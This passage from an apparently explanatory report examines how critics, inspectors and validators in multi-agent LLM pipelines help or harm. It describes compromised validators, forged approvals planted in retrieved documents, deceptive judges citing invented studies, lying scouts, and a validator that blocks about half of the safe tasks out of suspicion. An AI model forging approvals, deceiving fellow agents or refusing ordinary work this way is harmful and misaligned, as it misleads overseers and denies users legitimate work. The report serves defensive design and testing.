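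| Benchmark | Agent's model | Without critic | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 49.7–54.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 66.7–70.3% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 34.7–38.5% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 8.9–14.5% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3–31.1% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 12.2–16.7% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 6.9–8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 13.4–15.8% |
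| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 15.3–16.6% |

On HotPotQA, even the best version of the critic lowered MiniMax's score by about 26 points. The agent never scored higher with the critic than without it on HotPotQA or GAIA. On ALFWorld, the changes for GLM and MiniMax were too small to distinguish from chance.

The critic's AUROC of 0.94 is an average over three models. It was lowest, at 0.90, on MiniMax, which lost the most points. But it was 0.98 on Qwen, which also lost several points, so poor ranking does not explain the losses.

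AUROC is also a poor guide to false alarms in use, because it measures only the ranking and not where the developer sets the threshold. In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen got 58 right without the critic. With the critic, the software intervened at least three times on 78 questions. Qwen must have answered at least 36 of these correctly on its own. So the critic could rank failures well and still interrupt most of the tasks the agent could do.

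In that run, the critic turned 7 of 42 failures into successes and 11 of 58 successes into failures. At those rates, it would break even at an initial failure rate of 53%. The actual rate was 42%, so the score fell by 4 points.

Some of these changes would have happened without the critic, because an agent that repeats a task may get a different result. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that always picking the better of two runs would raise Qwen's score from 57% to 68%. If those were two ordinary runs, then in every 100 tasks a plain repeat would turn about 11 successes into failures and about 11 failures into successes. These chance changes should roughly cancel out in the total, but *r* and *d* include them along with the critic's effects.

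The paper also confuses counts with rates in one place. It correctly says that rescued runs outnumber spoiled ones whenever the critic helps on ALFWorld, but writes this as *d*/*r* < 1, which compares rates. In the pilot, *d*/*r* was about 4.7, so the rate of spoiling was much higher than the rate of rescue, even though fewer runs were spoiled than rescued.

A larger problem is that the appendix's combined counts for HotPotQA and GAIA do not fit the main results. For GLM, the counts are 58 rescues and 13 spoiled successes, which would be a gain of 14 points, but the critic never raised GLM's score on either benchmark. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence than the paper's comparison of *r* and *d* across models.

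### Interrupting an agent that already has the answer

The researchers examined runs that would have succeeded without the critic, and traced every failure to interventions in the agent's first two steps, when it already had the right answer. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The agent knew it was Laurie Metcalf, but the critic intervened and the agent began searching. The search triggered another intervention, and the agent eventually ran out of steps without answering. On HotPotQA, the share of MiniMax runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

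Delaying the critic's interventions helped only in some settings. When the critic could intervene only after the fifth step, Qwen scored 53% on HotPotQA, compared with 51% with the ordinary critic in that test and 57% with no critic. On ALFWorld, the same delay removed the gain from using a critic. Random interventions, made as often as the critic's, gave a score of 49% on HotPotQA, so the critic's choice of moment added little.

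A stronger warning did not reliably help either. It opened with "STOP" and told the agent to try a different approach, which is bad advice when the current approach is right. With it, Qwen's score rose from 49.7% under the standard warning to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

Even with perfect prediction, so that the critic intervened only in runs that were going to fail, HotPotQA scores would have risen by only 4 to 8 points. Perfectly choosing the better of two finished runs would have added 7 to 11 points. Choosing afterwards keeps both answers intact but still requires recognising the right one. In a small test, a language model that saw only the answers chose correctly 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

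### What carries over to planted errors

These agents worked alone and made their own mistakes, so we can infer little from the measured values of *r* and *d* about a pipeline with planted errors. A critic that can point to a wrong sales figure may rescue far more work than one that only predicts failure. A pipeline can also spoil work in ways that a single agent cannot, for example when an inspector replaces a correct figure and three later agents use the replacement.

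The formula itself does carry over, because it depends only on changes in outcomes. It shows why results from faulty runs can make a defence look more useful than it is. Planting errors raises *p*, which leaves more failures to correct and fewer successes to turn into failures.

Whether a Challenger helps on average depends on how often the coder is faulty. In the code-writing experiments by Huang and colleagues, the Challenger raised Self-collaboration's score by 27.4 points when the coder's prompt had been rewritten to plant errors, and lowered it by 1.6 points when there was no planted error. If a share *q* of runs had a faulty coder, the gains and losses would cancel when 27.4 × *q* = 1.6 × (1 − *q*), or at a *q* of about 5.5%. The Challenger would therefore raise the average score if more than about one run in 18 had a faulty coder.

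The 1.6-point loss is only two or three problems out of 164, so the true loss in clean runs might be zero. Either way, the trade-off is much better than in *The Intervention Paradox*. A checker that can compare code with a clear specification doesn't have to spoil much correct work.

### Keeping the original and asking less often

Even random bad advice may do little harm if the system can discard its results. In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied language models that guide a search for the best way to make predictions from a table of data. In each search, a model used earlier results to choose which of 96 designs to try next. After eight attempts, the system kept the best design it had found. For comparison, the researchers ran searches that chose designs at random.

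With Llama 3.1 8B as the critic, the search did worse than random choice on seven of eight datasets. In the worst case, the AUROC of the final design fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Even perfect choices could have improved on random search by less than 0.01 on any dataset, so the critic could do far more harm than good. Stronger critics usually did less harm, although a 70-billion-parameter model still did worse than random choice on five of six datasets.

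In a controlled test, Du and colleagues then replaced good choices with bad ones. Random choices did almost no harm because the system kept its best earlier result. Choices that consistently pointed in the wrong direction did more harm because they used up the limited attempts. When they allowed 20 attempts from a larger set of designs, most of the 8B critic's harm disappeared.

In this setting, a single model call both criticised and chose the next design, so the results do not isolate the effect of the criticism. It is still useful for a pipeline to keep the message that the checker rejected, so that a later agent or person can compare it with the revision. This works best where an independent check, such as a test program, can show which version is better.

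Another way to limit the harm is to call the critic only when the agent is likely to be wrong. In *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making*, Park, Im and Kwon (2026) call it when the agent's probabilities are spread evenly over many possible actions or when the top two actions are nearly tied.

Under their rule, criticism is worthwhile when the chance of an error exceeds *c* ÷ (*ρ* × *γ*), where *c* is the cost of asking, *ρ* is the chance that the critic corrects a wrong decision, and *γ* is the average benefit of a correction. The rule has no term for correct decisions that the critic overturns. Adding one, as in the formula from Vasudev and colleagues, would raise the threshold, and if the critic were bad enough, no level of doubt would justify asking it.

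Park and colleagues report that success on ALFWorld rose from 24.6% to 78.3%. But their system also trained the agent on its own successful runs, so the increase does not show how much selective criticism contributed. Criticism triggered by uncertainty can also miss planted errors. An analyst that receives sales of $65 million instead of $55 million can calculate the growth rate with complete confidence, so it would not trigger a check.

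### Roles that must object

When a role prompt requires an agent to object regardless of what it sees, the agent's objections can be nearly worthless as evidence of errors. They may still prompt a useful second look, but the other agents can't use them to decide which work needs one.

*RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) tested such a role in debates about harmful requests. A "devil" agent rejected each response, whether or not it was safe, and an "angel" agent supported it. The agent that gave the response then reconsidered it. In another version, a "Socratic" agent asked for evidence and clarification instead of taking a fixed side. The table shows the share of unsafe responses on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests.

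| Models in the debate | Ordinary debate | Devil and angel | Socratic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, Phi-3.5-mini | 28.8% | 24.9% | 21.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 8B, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 8B | 34.7% | 36.4% | 28.9% |

The devil and angel together reduced unsafe responses in the first group and slightly increased them in the second. In the first group, they also changed more answers from safe to unsafe than any other kind of debate did, but unsafe responses still fell overall because even more answers changed from unsafe to safe. This is the same trade-off between rescued and spoiled work, and the net effect depended on the models.

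Asad and colleagues never tested the devil without the angel, so it is unclear which of them caused the harmful changes. The Socratic agent did better in both groups, but it ran on GPT-4o-mini, while the devil and angel ran on the small models in the debate. The researchers report that a weaker questioner still helped. Asking for evidence is a sensible default for a challenger, because an agent with a correct answer can respond without abandoning that answer.

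Models do not always follow an instruction to object. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) studied a pipeline that assesses political statements from critical, balanced and charitable points of view. Another model judged whether each assessment matched its assigned role. In the main test, the critical agent kept to its role in 80% of runs and the charitable agent in 10%. The prompt told the charitable agent to put fact-check results ahead of its role, which explains part of the gap.

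The more detailed results do not support Dietrich's conclusion that critical roles hold their stance against the facts more firmly than charitable ones. Dietrich bases this on a critical agent that kept to its role in 78% of runs where it rated the statement as selectively distorted, but in those runs the facts favoured criticism. When the agent rated a statement as plausible, verified or a matter of opinion, it kept to the critical role in none of 56 runs. The charitable agent likewise never kept to its role when it rated a statement as distorted.

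Both agents therefore seem to have followed the evidence rather than their assigned roles. This is mildly reassuring about critics that have a fact-check report, but it is little evidence about a critic without one, which has nothing to weigh against an instruction to object. The comparison between roles is also weak because different models played the two roles and assigned the ratings themselves.

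### When debate spoils more answers than it fixes

Objections can also do harm when no agent has a checking role. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The agents answered a question separately, then read one another's reasoning and revised their answers over two rounds. The researchers compared the majority vote before and after the debate.

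| Questions | Groups that got worse | Groups that improved | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 10 | 0 | −8.0 to −0.8 points |
| General knowledge | 7 | 3 | −12.0 to +5.6 points |
| School mathematics | 4 | 6 | −6.8 to +4.4 points |

Across the debates, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. This can happen even if wrong arguments are no more persuasive than right ones. If 80 of 100 answers start out right and every answer has a 10% chance of switching, then on average eight right answers will become wrong and two wrong answers will become right. A group that starts with mostly right answers therefore benefits from debate only if wrong answers are much more likely to switch than right ones.

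The researchers also told the agents that they would receive a payoff for correct answers, to discourage them from agreeing just to please. The number of harmful changes did not fall much, and in many cases it rose.

Newer models may be less likely to change their answers when challenged. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) put models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.8-27B into pairs and privately told one agent to oppose the other's message. The agents that were opposed changed their chosen option in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% in an ordinary debate. Forced objections like these would do little harm but would also correct few errors. The paper suggests giving agents different information or tools rather than making them disagree.

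### Hostile reviewers for bug reports

Relentless objection makes more sense when most of the claims under review are false. Language models produce many plausible reports of software flaws that do not exist. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty after AI-generated reports pushed the share of reports that were confirmed below 5%. If 950 of 1,000 reports were false, a checker that caught 80% of false reports and wrongly rejected 10% of real ones would reject 760 false reports and five real ones, so more than 99% of its rejections would be right.

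*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) used hostile reviewers in this way over 31 days. Advocate agents argued that a suspected flaw was real, and attackers tried to disprove it. Many attackers saw only the claim, so that the advocate's reasoning would not influence them. A suspected flaw survived the first round only if the advocate gave a plausible way to exploit it and no attacker refuted it using the code. Survivors then went through a second round, a practical test, and review by a model from a different family.

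The reviewers rejected about 135 of roughly 171 suspected flaws (79%). They rejected 25 of 30 (83%) in the two projects that used the final procedure throughout. The work led to four entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and eight other security fixes that maintainers accepted. The outside reviewer from another model family rejected about five reports that had passed the earlier rounds.

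These outcomes show that the process could find real flaws, but a high rejection rate alone does not show that the rejections were accurate. Agarwal did not measure how many of the rejected flaws were real. If one in 20 rejections was wrong, the process would have discarded about seven real flaws. Agarwal also ran the project alone, changed the procedure along the way, and did not test it with individual parts removed, so it is unknown how much the hostile reviewers contributed.

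At least one rejection was wrong. The reviewers unanimously dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a library for managing colours in images, because an attacker would need a file of at least 174 MB and had no plausible way to deliver it. Agarwal overruled them after another agent, assigned to look for new ways to trigger the flaw, found one that needed only 4.8 KB. The flaw became one of the four CVE entries.

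Hostile reviewers can also confirm a flaw that doesn't exist. In an early project on OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic, ten reviewers unanimously confirmed a flaw that would have let attackers decrypt messages. They had all assumed that a message with valid padding, the filler added before encryption, must also have yielded the right key. Another agent, which had not seen their discussion, compiled the software and ran three test cases. The software returned the same result for both wrong keys, so an attacker could learn nothing from it, and the flaw did not exist. Agarwal then required a practical test before reporting any security flaw.

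## What happens when the inspector itself is faulty or compromised?

A faulty or compromised inspector with the power to correct every message can introduce errors into any of them. The harm depends on what the other agents can still check for themselves and what the inspector's approval can trigger. In one test of a compromised inspector, every unsafe action went ahead until the researchers added a permission check outside the language models, which stopped them all.

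### Why the role concentrates risk

In the sales pipeline, a faulty analyst can get the growth rate wrong, but a faulty inspector can change the sales figure, the growth rate and the final text, and delete warnings from any agent that notices.

Huang and colleagues did not test a faulty Inspector, but AutoInject, their method of altering messages, requires the same access as the Inspector. When they used it on the coder's messages alone, Self-collaboration lost nearly half its score. A compromised Inspector could also alter the analyst's plan and the tester's report, so it could probably do more damage.

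Rewriting can also remove the contradictions that would expose a dishonest source. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Claude model used reports from four scouts to make decisions, such as which route to take. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the model that a source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted honest reports. As the scout lied more often, accuracy fell to 62% for the Sonnet models but stayed near 85% for Mythos 5. If an inspector had rewritten all four reports to agree, even Mythos 5 would have had no contradiction to find.

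The other agents may also check less because there is an inspector. There is little direct evidence, but this would fit the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of coders. People may become less careful too. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) warns that its own auditing method can look more reliable than a simple vote and lead users to trust the result too much.

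Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems. They point out that central control can make a system easier to monitor but also make a controller failure more damaging. They found much less direct evidence on such failures than on how attacks spread between agents.

### Faulty instructors and faulty workers

In a small test on the Python problems, Huang and colleagues moved the fault from the agent that writes the code to an agent that directs it. In Camel, this was the "user" that instructs the assistant, and in MetaGPT it was the product manager.

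| System | No errors | Faulty worker | Faulty instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camel | 62.2% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| MetaGPT | 50.0% | 26.8% | 22.0% |

The faulty instructor did more harm in both systems. Huang and colleagues suggest that Camel's assistant struggles to recognise a bad instruction because its role is to follow instructions. An agent that receives an inspector's message is in a similar position, since the message arrives as already corrected.

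The result is suggestive at best. The gaps are about seven and eight problems out of 164, which could easily be chance. Camel's user agent also delivers the final result, in addition to giving instructions.

The figures may not be directly comparable either. The paper describes this as a test of rewritten prompts, but both worker scores match the ones it reports for altered messages. Elsewhere, the paper reports a score of 32.5% for Camel's faulty assistant with a rewritten prompt. If the instructor scores come from rewritten prompts, the gap in Camel would be 7.2 points instead of 4.0.

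### The worst that each power allows

A checker can have the power to object, block or rewrite. The table compares the worst a faulty or compromised checker could do with each power.

| Power | Worst case | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Other agents abandon or damage correct work | They can keep the work and ask for evidence |
| Block or approve | All work stops, or every error passes | The gate cannot change what a message contains |
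| Rewrite | Any message can carry a new error, and warnings can disappear | Only records or checks that the inspector cannot alter |

Even an inspector's power to object can do harm, depending on how other agents respond. In *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge* (Ming, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a critic told models that their answers to school science questions looked wrong, without giving a reason. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 76.0%, although it was instructed to assess the criticism and revise only when warranted. The accuracy of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell only from 98% to 93%.

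Invented evidence made the critic more persuasive. Qwen-2.5-32B lost about 6 points to unexplained criticism but fell from 89.6% to 68.0% when the critic cited made-up studies and statistics. These models are all old, but the false accusations in Mao and colleagues' experiment show that newer ones can still damage correct work.

Some of the conditions that made those accusations more harmful are common in pipelines. Average harm, measured as the share of later operations that failed, was 36% when the accusation carried a superior's authority. It was also about 36% when the agent delegated work to other agents, compared with 12% in tasks that continued over a long period. Checkers usually object to work that an agent has just finished. Agents in that position were 7 percentage points less likely to resist the accusation based on the evidence than agents that had inherited the work with saved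 evidence, although average harm was about the same.

The software around a critic can let it do more than object. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a critic can read the state of an application but is instructed not to change anything. If it finds a mistake, it writes a corrected next step in code, and the main agent is instructed to run that code next. A compromised critic could therefore change the application through the main agent.

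An objection can also block a task. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) describes an agent trying to arrange a meeting between a professor and several teaching assistants. One faulty participant could often delay the meeting beyond the requested week by raising a conflict or asking to postpone. With one model, the professor's agent often booked the meeting and then cancelled it, while with another it often left the meeting unbooked as it waited for the professor to decide. The task had not specified how many people had to attend or who could postpone, so the faulty agent could delay the meeting without a formal veto.

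A gate with a binding veto can block everything, but it cannot change a figure from $55 million to $65 million. It could still mislead by passing the wrong figure and blocking the correction. If a gate approves everything, the pipeline works roughly as it would without one, unless other agents treat the approval as permission to act.

### A compromised validator

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested what happens when an approval does trigger an action. A supervisor passed each task in turn to a researcher that gathered information, a validator that approved or rejected the task, and an executor that could change a database of email records. The researcher and validator ran on a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. The team ran the full set of 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, three times.

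The first attack replaced the validator with a program that forged an approval for every task. Without further protection, all the unsafe actions ran. The researchers then added a permission check to the executor, written in ordinary code. It required a signed approval for the specific task and looked up whether a separate policy allowed the action. With this check, none of the unsafe actions ran and all the safe ones still did, even though the validator remained compromised.

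The validator failed completely by design, because its replacement never consulted a language model. The experiment therefore shows only what can happen after an attacker takes over a validator, not how easily an attacker could do so.

The protection came from the policy check, not the signature. In a single run of the 60 tasks, Safin and colleagues gave the attacker the secret key for signing approvals. The signature check alone stopped no unsafe actions, while the policy check alone stopped all of them. A valid signature shows that an approval came from someone with the key, but not that the action is allowed. Signatures might still stop an attacker without the key, but this experiment did not test that.

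The policy's perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the main policy copied the safe and unsafe labels that the researchers used for scoring. They also wrote a second policy without using the labels, which listed the actions that agents could take and the data each action could touch. It gave the same protection, but the researchers had written the tasks too. The result shows that code can enforce a good policy when a model's judgement fails, but writing a good policy for a less tidy set of tasks may be much harder.

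### An honest validator and forged approvals

In the second attack, the validator was honest, but the researcher agent retrieved a document claiming that the task already had approval. The validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it treated the claim as so suspicious that it also blocked 49.1% of the safe ones. An attacker who cannot get a harmful action approved may therefore still stop much of the ordinary work.

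That figure comes from the pipeline with the permission check. Without the check, the validator blocked 59.3%. The check probably did not cause the difference, because it acts only after the validator approves. The rate varied widely between the three runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 70%.

Safin and colleagues then placed a filter between the researcher and the validator. The filter was another call to the same model, instructed to remove claims of earlier approval and leave the rest of the message unchanged. The share of safe tasks blocked fell to 7.4%. The validator now approved three of the 72 unsafe tasks (4.2%), and the permission check stopped all three. Safin and colleagues suggest that the validator had previously rejected tasks out of general suspicion, and that without the forged claim it had to judge the tasks themselves.

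The filter removed the forged claim in 97.2% of cases, but the claims were easy to spot, and a more careful attacker could make them harder to recognise. The filter is also a small inspector that can delete text before the validator reads it, so a faulty filter could remove a genuine warning. It could not authorise an action by itself, so the permission check would still limit any action that followed.

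### Failure without an attacker

A checking system can also fail because of an ordinary software problem. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, built agents to search for a proof about error-correcting codes, which allow a message to be recovered when part of a transmission is lost. The problem was open, so the system had no known answer to compare with and relied on language models to check its arguments. The three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total.

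Whenever an agent claimed a complete proof, three verifiers (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) reviewed it, and all three had to approve it. If a verifier returned an error or a response the software could not read, the software recorded a rejection.

Twelve attempts reached the verifiers. In ten of them, the Claude verifier returned an unreadable response or an error, so approval was impossible whatever the other two verifiers decided. The runs finished normally, and the researchers got no warning that the panel had not worked. The records listed both verifier failures and mathematical objections as rejections.

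Because the system required all three verifiers to agree and counted errors as rejections, an error in any one verifier was enough to reject a proof. Each rule seems cautious by itself. The first makes a false proof less likely to pass, and the second prevents unchecked work from getting through.

The malfunction probably did not change the outcome of these 12 events, because the GPT verifier rejected every attempt on its merits. But a correct proof would also have failed in the ten affected events. Xu and colleagues recommend recording abstentions separately from rejections and alerting the operator to each abstention. The software could then repeat the missing review instead of treating it as a judgement.

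The Gemini verifier approved three claimed solutions to the problem that the GPT verifier rejected, so a system with Gemini as its only verifier would have announced a solution three times. No expert assessed the disputed attempts. Gemini had written most of the attempts that reached the panel, and it is unclear whether the benefit came from using a different model, from getting a second opinion of any kind, or from not letting a model grade its own work.

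### Critiques stored as facts

The same system kept a library of lemmas, smaller results that later agents could use in their proofs. A language model extracted them from the attempted proofs and the verifiers' reviews. Of the 93 lemmas added, 24 came from reviews, and every review was of a rejected attempt.

A critique often contains statements that hold only within the argument it attacks. A reviewer might write that an equation gives *p* = 3/7 to show that the author's conclusion is wrong. The extraction rule kept the statement and its derivation but dropped their role in a refutation. A later agent could then read *p* = 3/7 as an established result, much as monitors in *Silence Is Endorsement* accepted authorisations that had lost the label "unverified".

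At least 21 of the 24 lemmas later appeared in answers to agents that consulted the library. They were in 174 of 1,469 such answers (11.8%). Almost all of these answers went to the run that used GPT-5.4 to write proofs. None of that run's own attempts had reached the verifiers, so the lemmas came from reviews in the other runs.

These numbers show where the lemmas came from and where they went, but not how many were false or whether they spoiled a proof. Some were true but useless. No attempt passed verification, so the other 69 lemmas had not passed it either. The study covers three runs on one problem and 12 verification events, so it is best read as a demonstration of how such failures happen rather than a measure of their frequency.

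Xu and colleagues suggest either labelling each lemma with its source, such as "established while refuting this attempt", or not extracting lemmas from critiques at all. The system already recorded which attempt each lemma came from, but did not use that information when deciding what to store.

### Adding a second checker

A second checker is the most obvious protection against a faulty first one. Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of wrong messages, and an objection from either is enough to stop a message. Out of 1,000 wrong messages, the first misses 200. If the second checker's misses are independent, it misses 20% of those 200, which leaves 40:

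0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

If the two checkers have exactly the same blind spots, the second misses all 200 and the combined miss rate stays at 20%. Most pairs will probably fall somewhere between. For two checkers with the same miss rate *m*, and a correlation of *r* between their misses, the combined miss rate is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

With *m* at 20% and *r* at 0.3, this gives 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.088, or 8.8%. The second checker still removes more than half of the remaining errors, but more than twice as many get through as would if the two checkers' misses were independent.

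An inspector is likely to share many errors with the agent it checks if both are copies of the same model. Anthropic reports that agents built on one model often make the same choice, even when they have many options. In one test, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their code branch the same name. Anthropic concludes that when one such agent makes a bad decision, many others will probably make it too.

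Using different models should help, though models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports 60% agreement, but this figure cannot be used as *r* in the formula. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer, while *r* is how often one checker misses an error that the other has missed.

Some evidence suggests that agents deliberately paired for unequal expertise can protect each other. *The Capability Paradox* (Liu, Holz and colleagues, 2026) reports that such pairings cut the success rate from 52.8% to 2.0% for attacks that disguised harmful requests as legitimate work.

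A second checker raises the question of who checks it. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying claims between agents, argues that this regress is built into any system where one model judges another. A developer needs the right answers to measure a judge's accuracy, but tests supply only some of them, and a stronger judge would need testing in turn. *Pramana* is right that more judges cannot provide certainty, but a second checker can still be worth having if it catches errors the first one misses. The chain can also end in something other than a model's opinion, such as a database record or a computer-checked proof.

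If both checkers can rewrite messages, the second can repair the first one's errors, but nobody checks the second one's changes, and an attacker could insert an error at either checker. Limiting the second checker to comparing the original with the rewrite and raising an alarm avoids most of these problems.

### Voting rules

With three or more checkers, the developer must decide how many approvals a message needs. Suppose each of three checkers misses 20% of wrong messages and objects to 10% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows how often the panel makes each kind of mistake, first with all three working normally and then with one compromised.

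| Approvals needed | Wrong messages passed | Correct messages blocked | Wrong messages passed if one checker always approves | Correct messages blocked if one always objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 27.1% | 4% | 100% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 2.8% | 36% | 19% |
| Any one | 48.8% | 0.1% | 100% | 1% |

Requiring all three approvals lets the fewest errors through, even when one checker approves everything, but it allows a single faulty checker to stop all work. If any one approval is enough, a single faulty checker can let every error through. A majority rule prevents one checker from deciding every case alone, although a compromised member still does considerable damage. If the checkers shared blind spots, more wrong messages would get through under the first two rules than the figures show.

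Xu and colleagues recorded 12 verification events. Requiring approval from all three verifiers, or from two of the three, would have meant accepting nothing. Requiring only one approval would have let through the three disputed attempts. The majority rule would therefore have blocked those attempts without giving the broken Claude verifier a veto.

Yang and colleagues mention a classical result from distributed computing that guarantees agreement only if fewer than a third of the members are faulty, so a group needs at least four members to tolerate one fault. The result assumes that members must reach agreement by exchanging messages, and it does not directly apply to a vote that trusted software counts. In either case, counting faulty members is misleading if all the members run on the same model, because an attack that works on one may work on all of them.

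### Checks by ordinary code

An agent's report of a pass needs to be verified, and code can sometimes do this without another model's opinion. When an agent says it has fixed a fault, a program can inspect the code or run a test to see whether the change is there. *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) did this for ten fixes that agents had declared in a working audit system.

Persuasive wording will not make a program accept a forged approval, but the program can have faults of its own, and they can go unnoticed for just as long. The rule that turned the Claude verifier's errors into rejections was ordinary code. In the same system, a limit was supposed to stop agents from creating more agents beyond a depth of five. It worked when GPT-5.4 wrote the proofs, but a run with Gemini reached a depth of 108, and nothing in the output revealed this. Developers therefore need to test such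 checks with every model they use, including cases where a component returns an error.

### Limits on what an approval can trigger

The permission check in the experiment by Safin and colleagues reduced what a wrong approval could do, but it did not make the validator more accurate. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) draws on earlier work that splits one agent's trust in another into three parts: how readily it accepts the other's claims, what that acceptance authorises, and how quickly the permission can be withdrawn. A developer can limit what acceptance authorises and make permission quicker to withdraw even without knowing whether the checker is reliable.

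The same approach works against false objections. When Mao and colleagues blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited new evidence or a user confirmed, agents still accepted the false accusation in 23% of runs but damaged the work in only 12%. The block therefore often prevented damage after the agent had been misled.

Permissions are much less useful against false content. A policy can stop the writer agent from deleting files or emailing customers, but it can't detect a wrong sales figure in a permitted report. If a compromised inspector changes $55 million to $65 million, the system needs to compare the message with the accounts or with the research agent's original to catch the error.

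Stopping a compromised inspector does not undo the changes it has already made. Yang and colleagues note that errors can remain in memory, documents and delegated permissions after their source is gone, and that researchers have tested recovery less directly than prevention. An inspector's rewrites would be easier to reverse if the pipeline kept each original message in a log the inspector could not edit and recorded which later work used the rewritten version.

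## How can a checking role be tested before it is relied on?

A developer can test a checker by running each task with and without planted errors, and running both versions with and without the checker. A small test can reveal a very bad checker, but distinguishing a slightly helpful checker from a slightly harmful one takes hundreds of tasks.

### Running every task four ways

The test needs tasks with known answers that resemble the pipeline's ordinary work. The developer can then follow these steps:

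1. Use some of the tasks to adjust the checker's prompt and thresholds, and keep the rest for the final test.
2. Make a seeded copy of each test task by planting one error in one message.
3. Write down in advance what the checker must achieve.
4. Run the clean and seeded copies with and without the checker.
5. Repeat the runs without the checker, to see how many results change by chance.
6. For each run, record whether the checker objected, whether the final output was right, and how many tokens and how much time the run used. In seeded runs, also record whether a correction reached the final output.

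The clean tasks should include some that look suspicious. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) tests whether an agent can tell a faulty validation program from unusual data. The test used 15 unmodified batches of files alongside batches with planted faults. Some of the unmodified batches had statistics like those of the faulty ones, for example because the structures really lacked hydrogen atoms. An agent that treats anything unusual as a fault would raise false alarms on these.

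The table shows invented results for 100 tasks.

| Measure | Seeded copies | Clean copies |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the checker | 20 | 90 |
| Tasks where the checker objected | 85 | 15 |
| Wrong outputs that became right | 44 | 2 |
| Right outputs that became wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Right with the checker | 60 | 82 |
| Tokens per task without the checker | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Tokens per task with the checker | 32,000 | 26,000 |

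On the seeded copies, this checker detects 85% of the errors and triples the number of right outputs, a gain of 40 points, although only 44 of its 85 detections led to a repaired output. On the clean copies, it spoils ten right outputs and repairs two wrong ones, a loss of 8 points, and the pipeline uses 30% more tokens. If a share *q* of ordinary tasks contained an error like the planted ones, the gains and losses would cancel when 40 × *q* = 8 × (1 − *q*), or at a *q* of about 17%. Below that share, the pipeline would do better without the checker.

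In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) built agents that prepare input files for GEOS, a program that simulates carbon dioxide stored underground. They tested a critic on 12 pairs of inputs, each with a valid and a defective version, and set the pass marks beforehand. The critic caught all 12 defects but approved only one of the 12 valid inputs unchanged, so they left it out of the system. The 95% confidence interval for its approval rate on valid inputs was 1.5% to 35.4%. Even at the top of that range, the critic would fail to approve nearly two-thirds of valid inputs unchanged, so 12 pairs were enough to reject it.

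### What a pilot of 50 tasks can tell

A pilot can estimate whether a critic is worth using in practice. It should use ordinary tasks, since planted errors make a critic look more useful than it is. Suppose a pipeline fails 10 of 50 tasks without a critic. With the critic, four of those failures become successes and two of the 40 successes become failures, so the pipeline fails eight tasks instead of 10.

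| Quantity | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate without the critic | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| Failures rescued | 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| Successes spoiled | 2 of 40 | 5% | 1% to 17% |
| Change in success rate | +2 of 50 | +4 points | −6 to +14 points |

The break-even formula gives a failure rate of 11%, so the critic seems worth using at 20%. But at the unfavourable ends of the two middle intervals, the break-even rate would be about 50%. The result is based on six tasks whose outcome changed, four for the better and two for the worse, and chance would often produce a split like that. If the same rates held in a larger test, the interval would exclude zero at about 280 tasks. A test would need about 580 tasks to have an 80% chance of producing an interval that excludes zero.

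The gain in the household-chores pilot by Vasudev and colleagues was similarly uncertain. The likely counts of rescued and spoiled runs give an interval of about −2 to +11 points, even if one treats three runs of the same task as independent.

Large losses are much easier to see. The same researchers' critic cost one model about 26 points on HotPotQA, and a pilot of 50 tasks would very probably have revealed the loss. A developer can use a small pilot to rule out a critic this harmful, then keep counting rescued and spoiled tasks as more results come in.

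### Whether the agent could have known better

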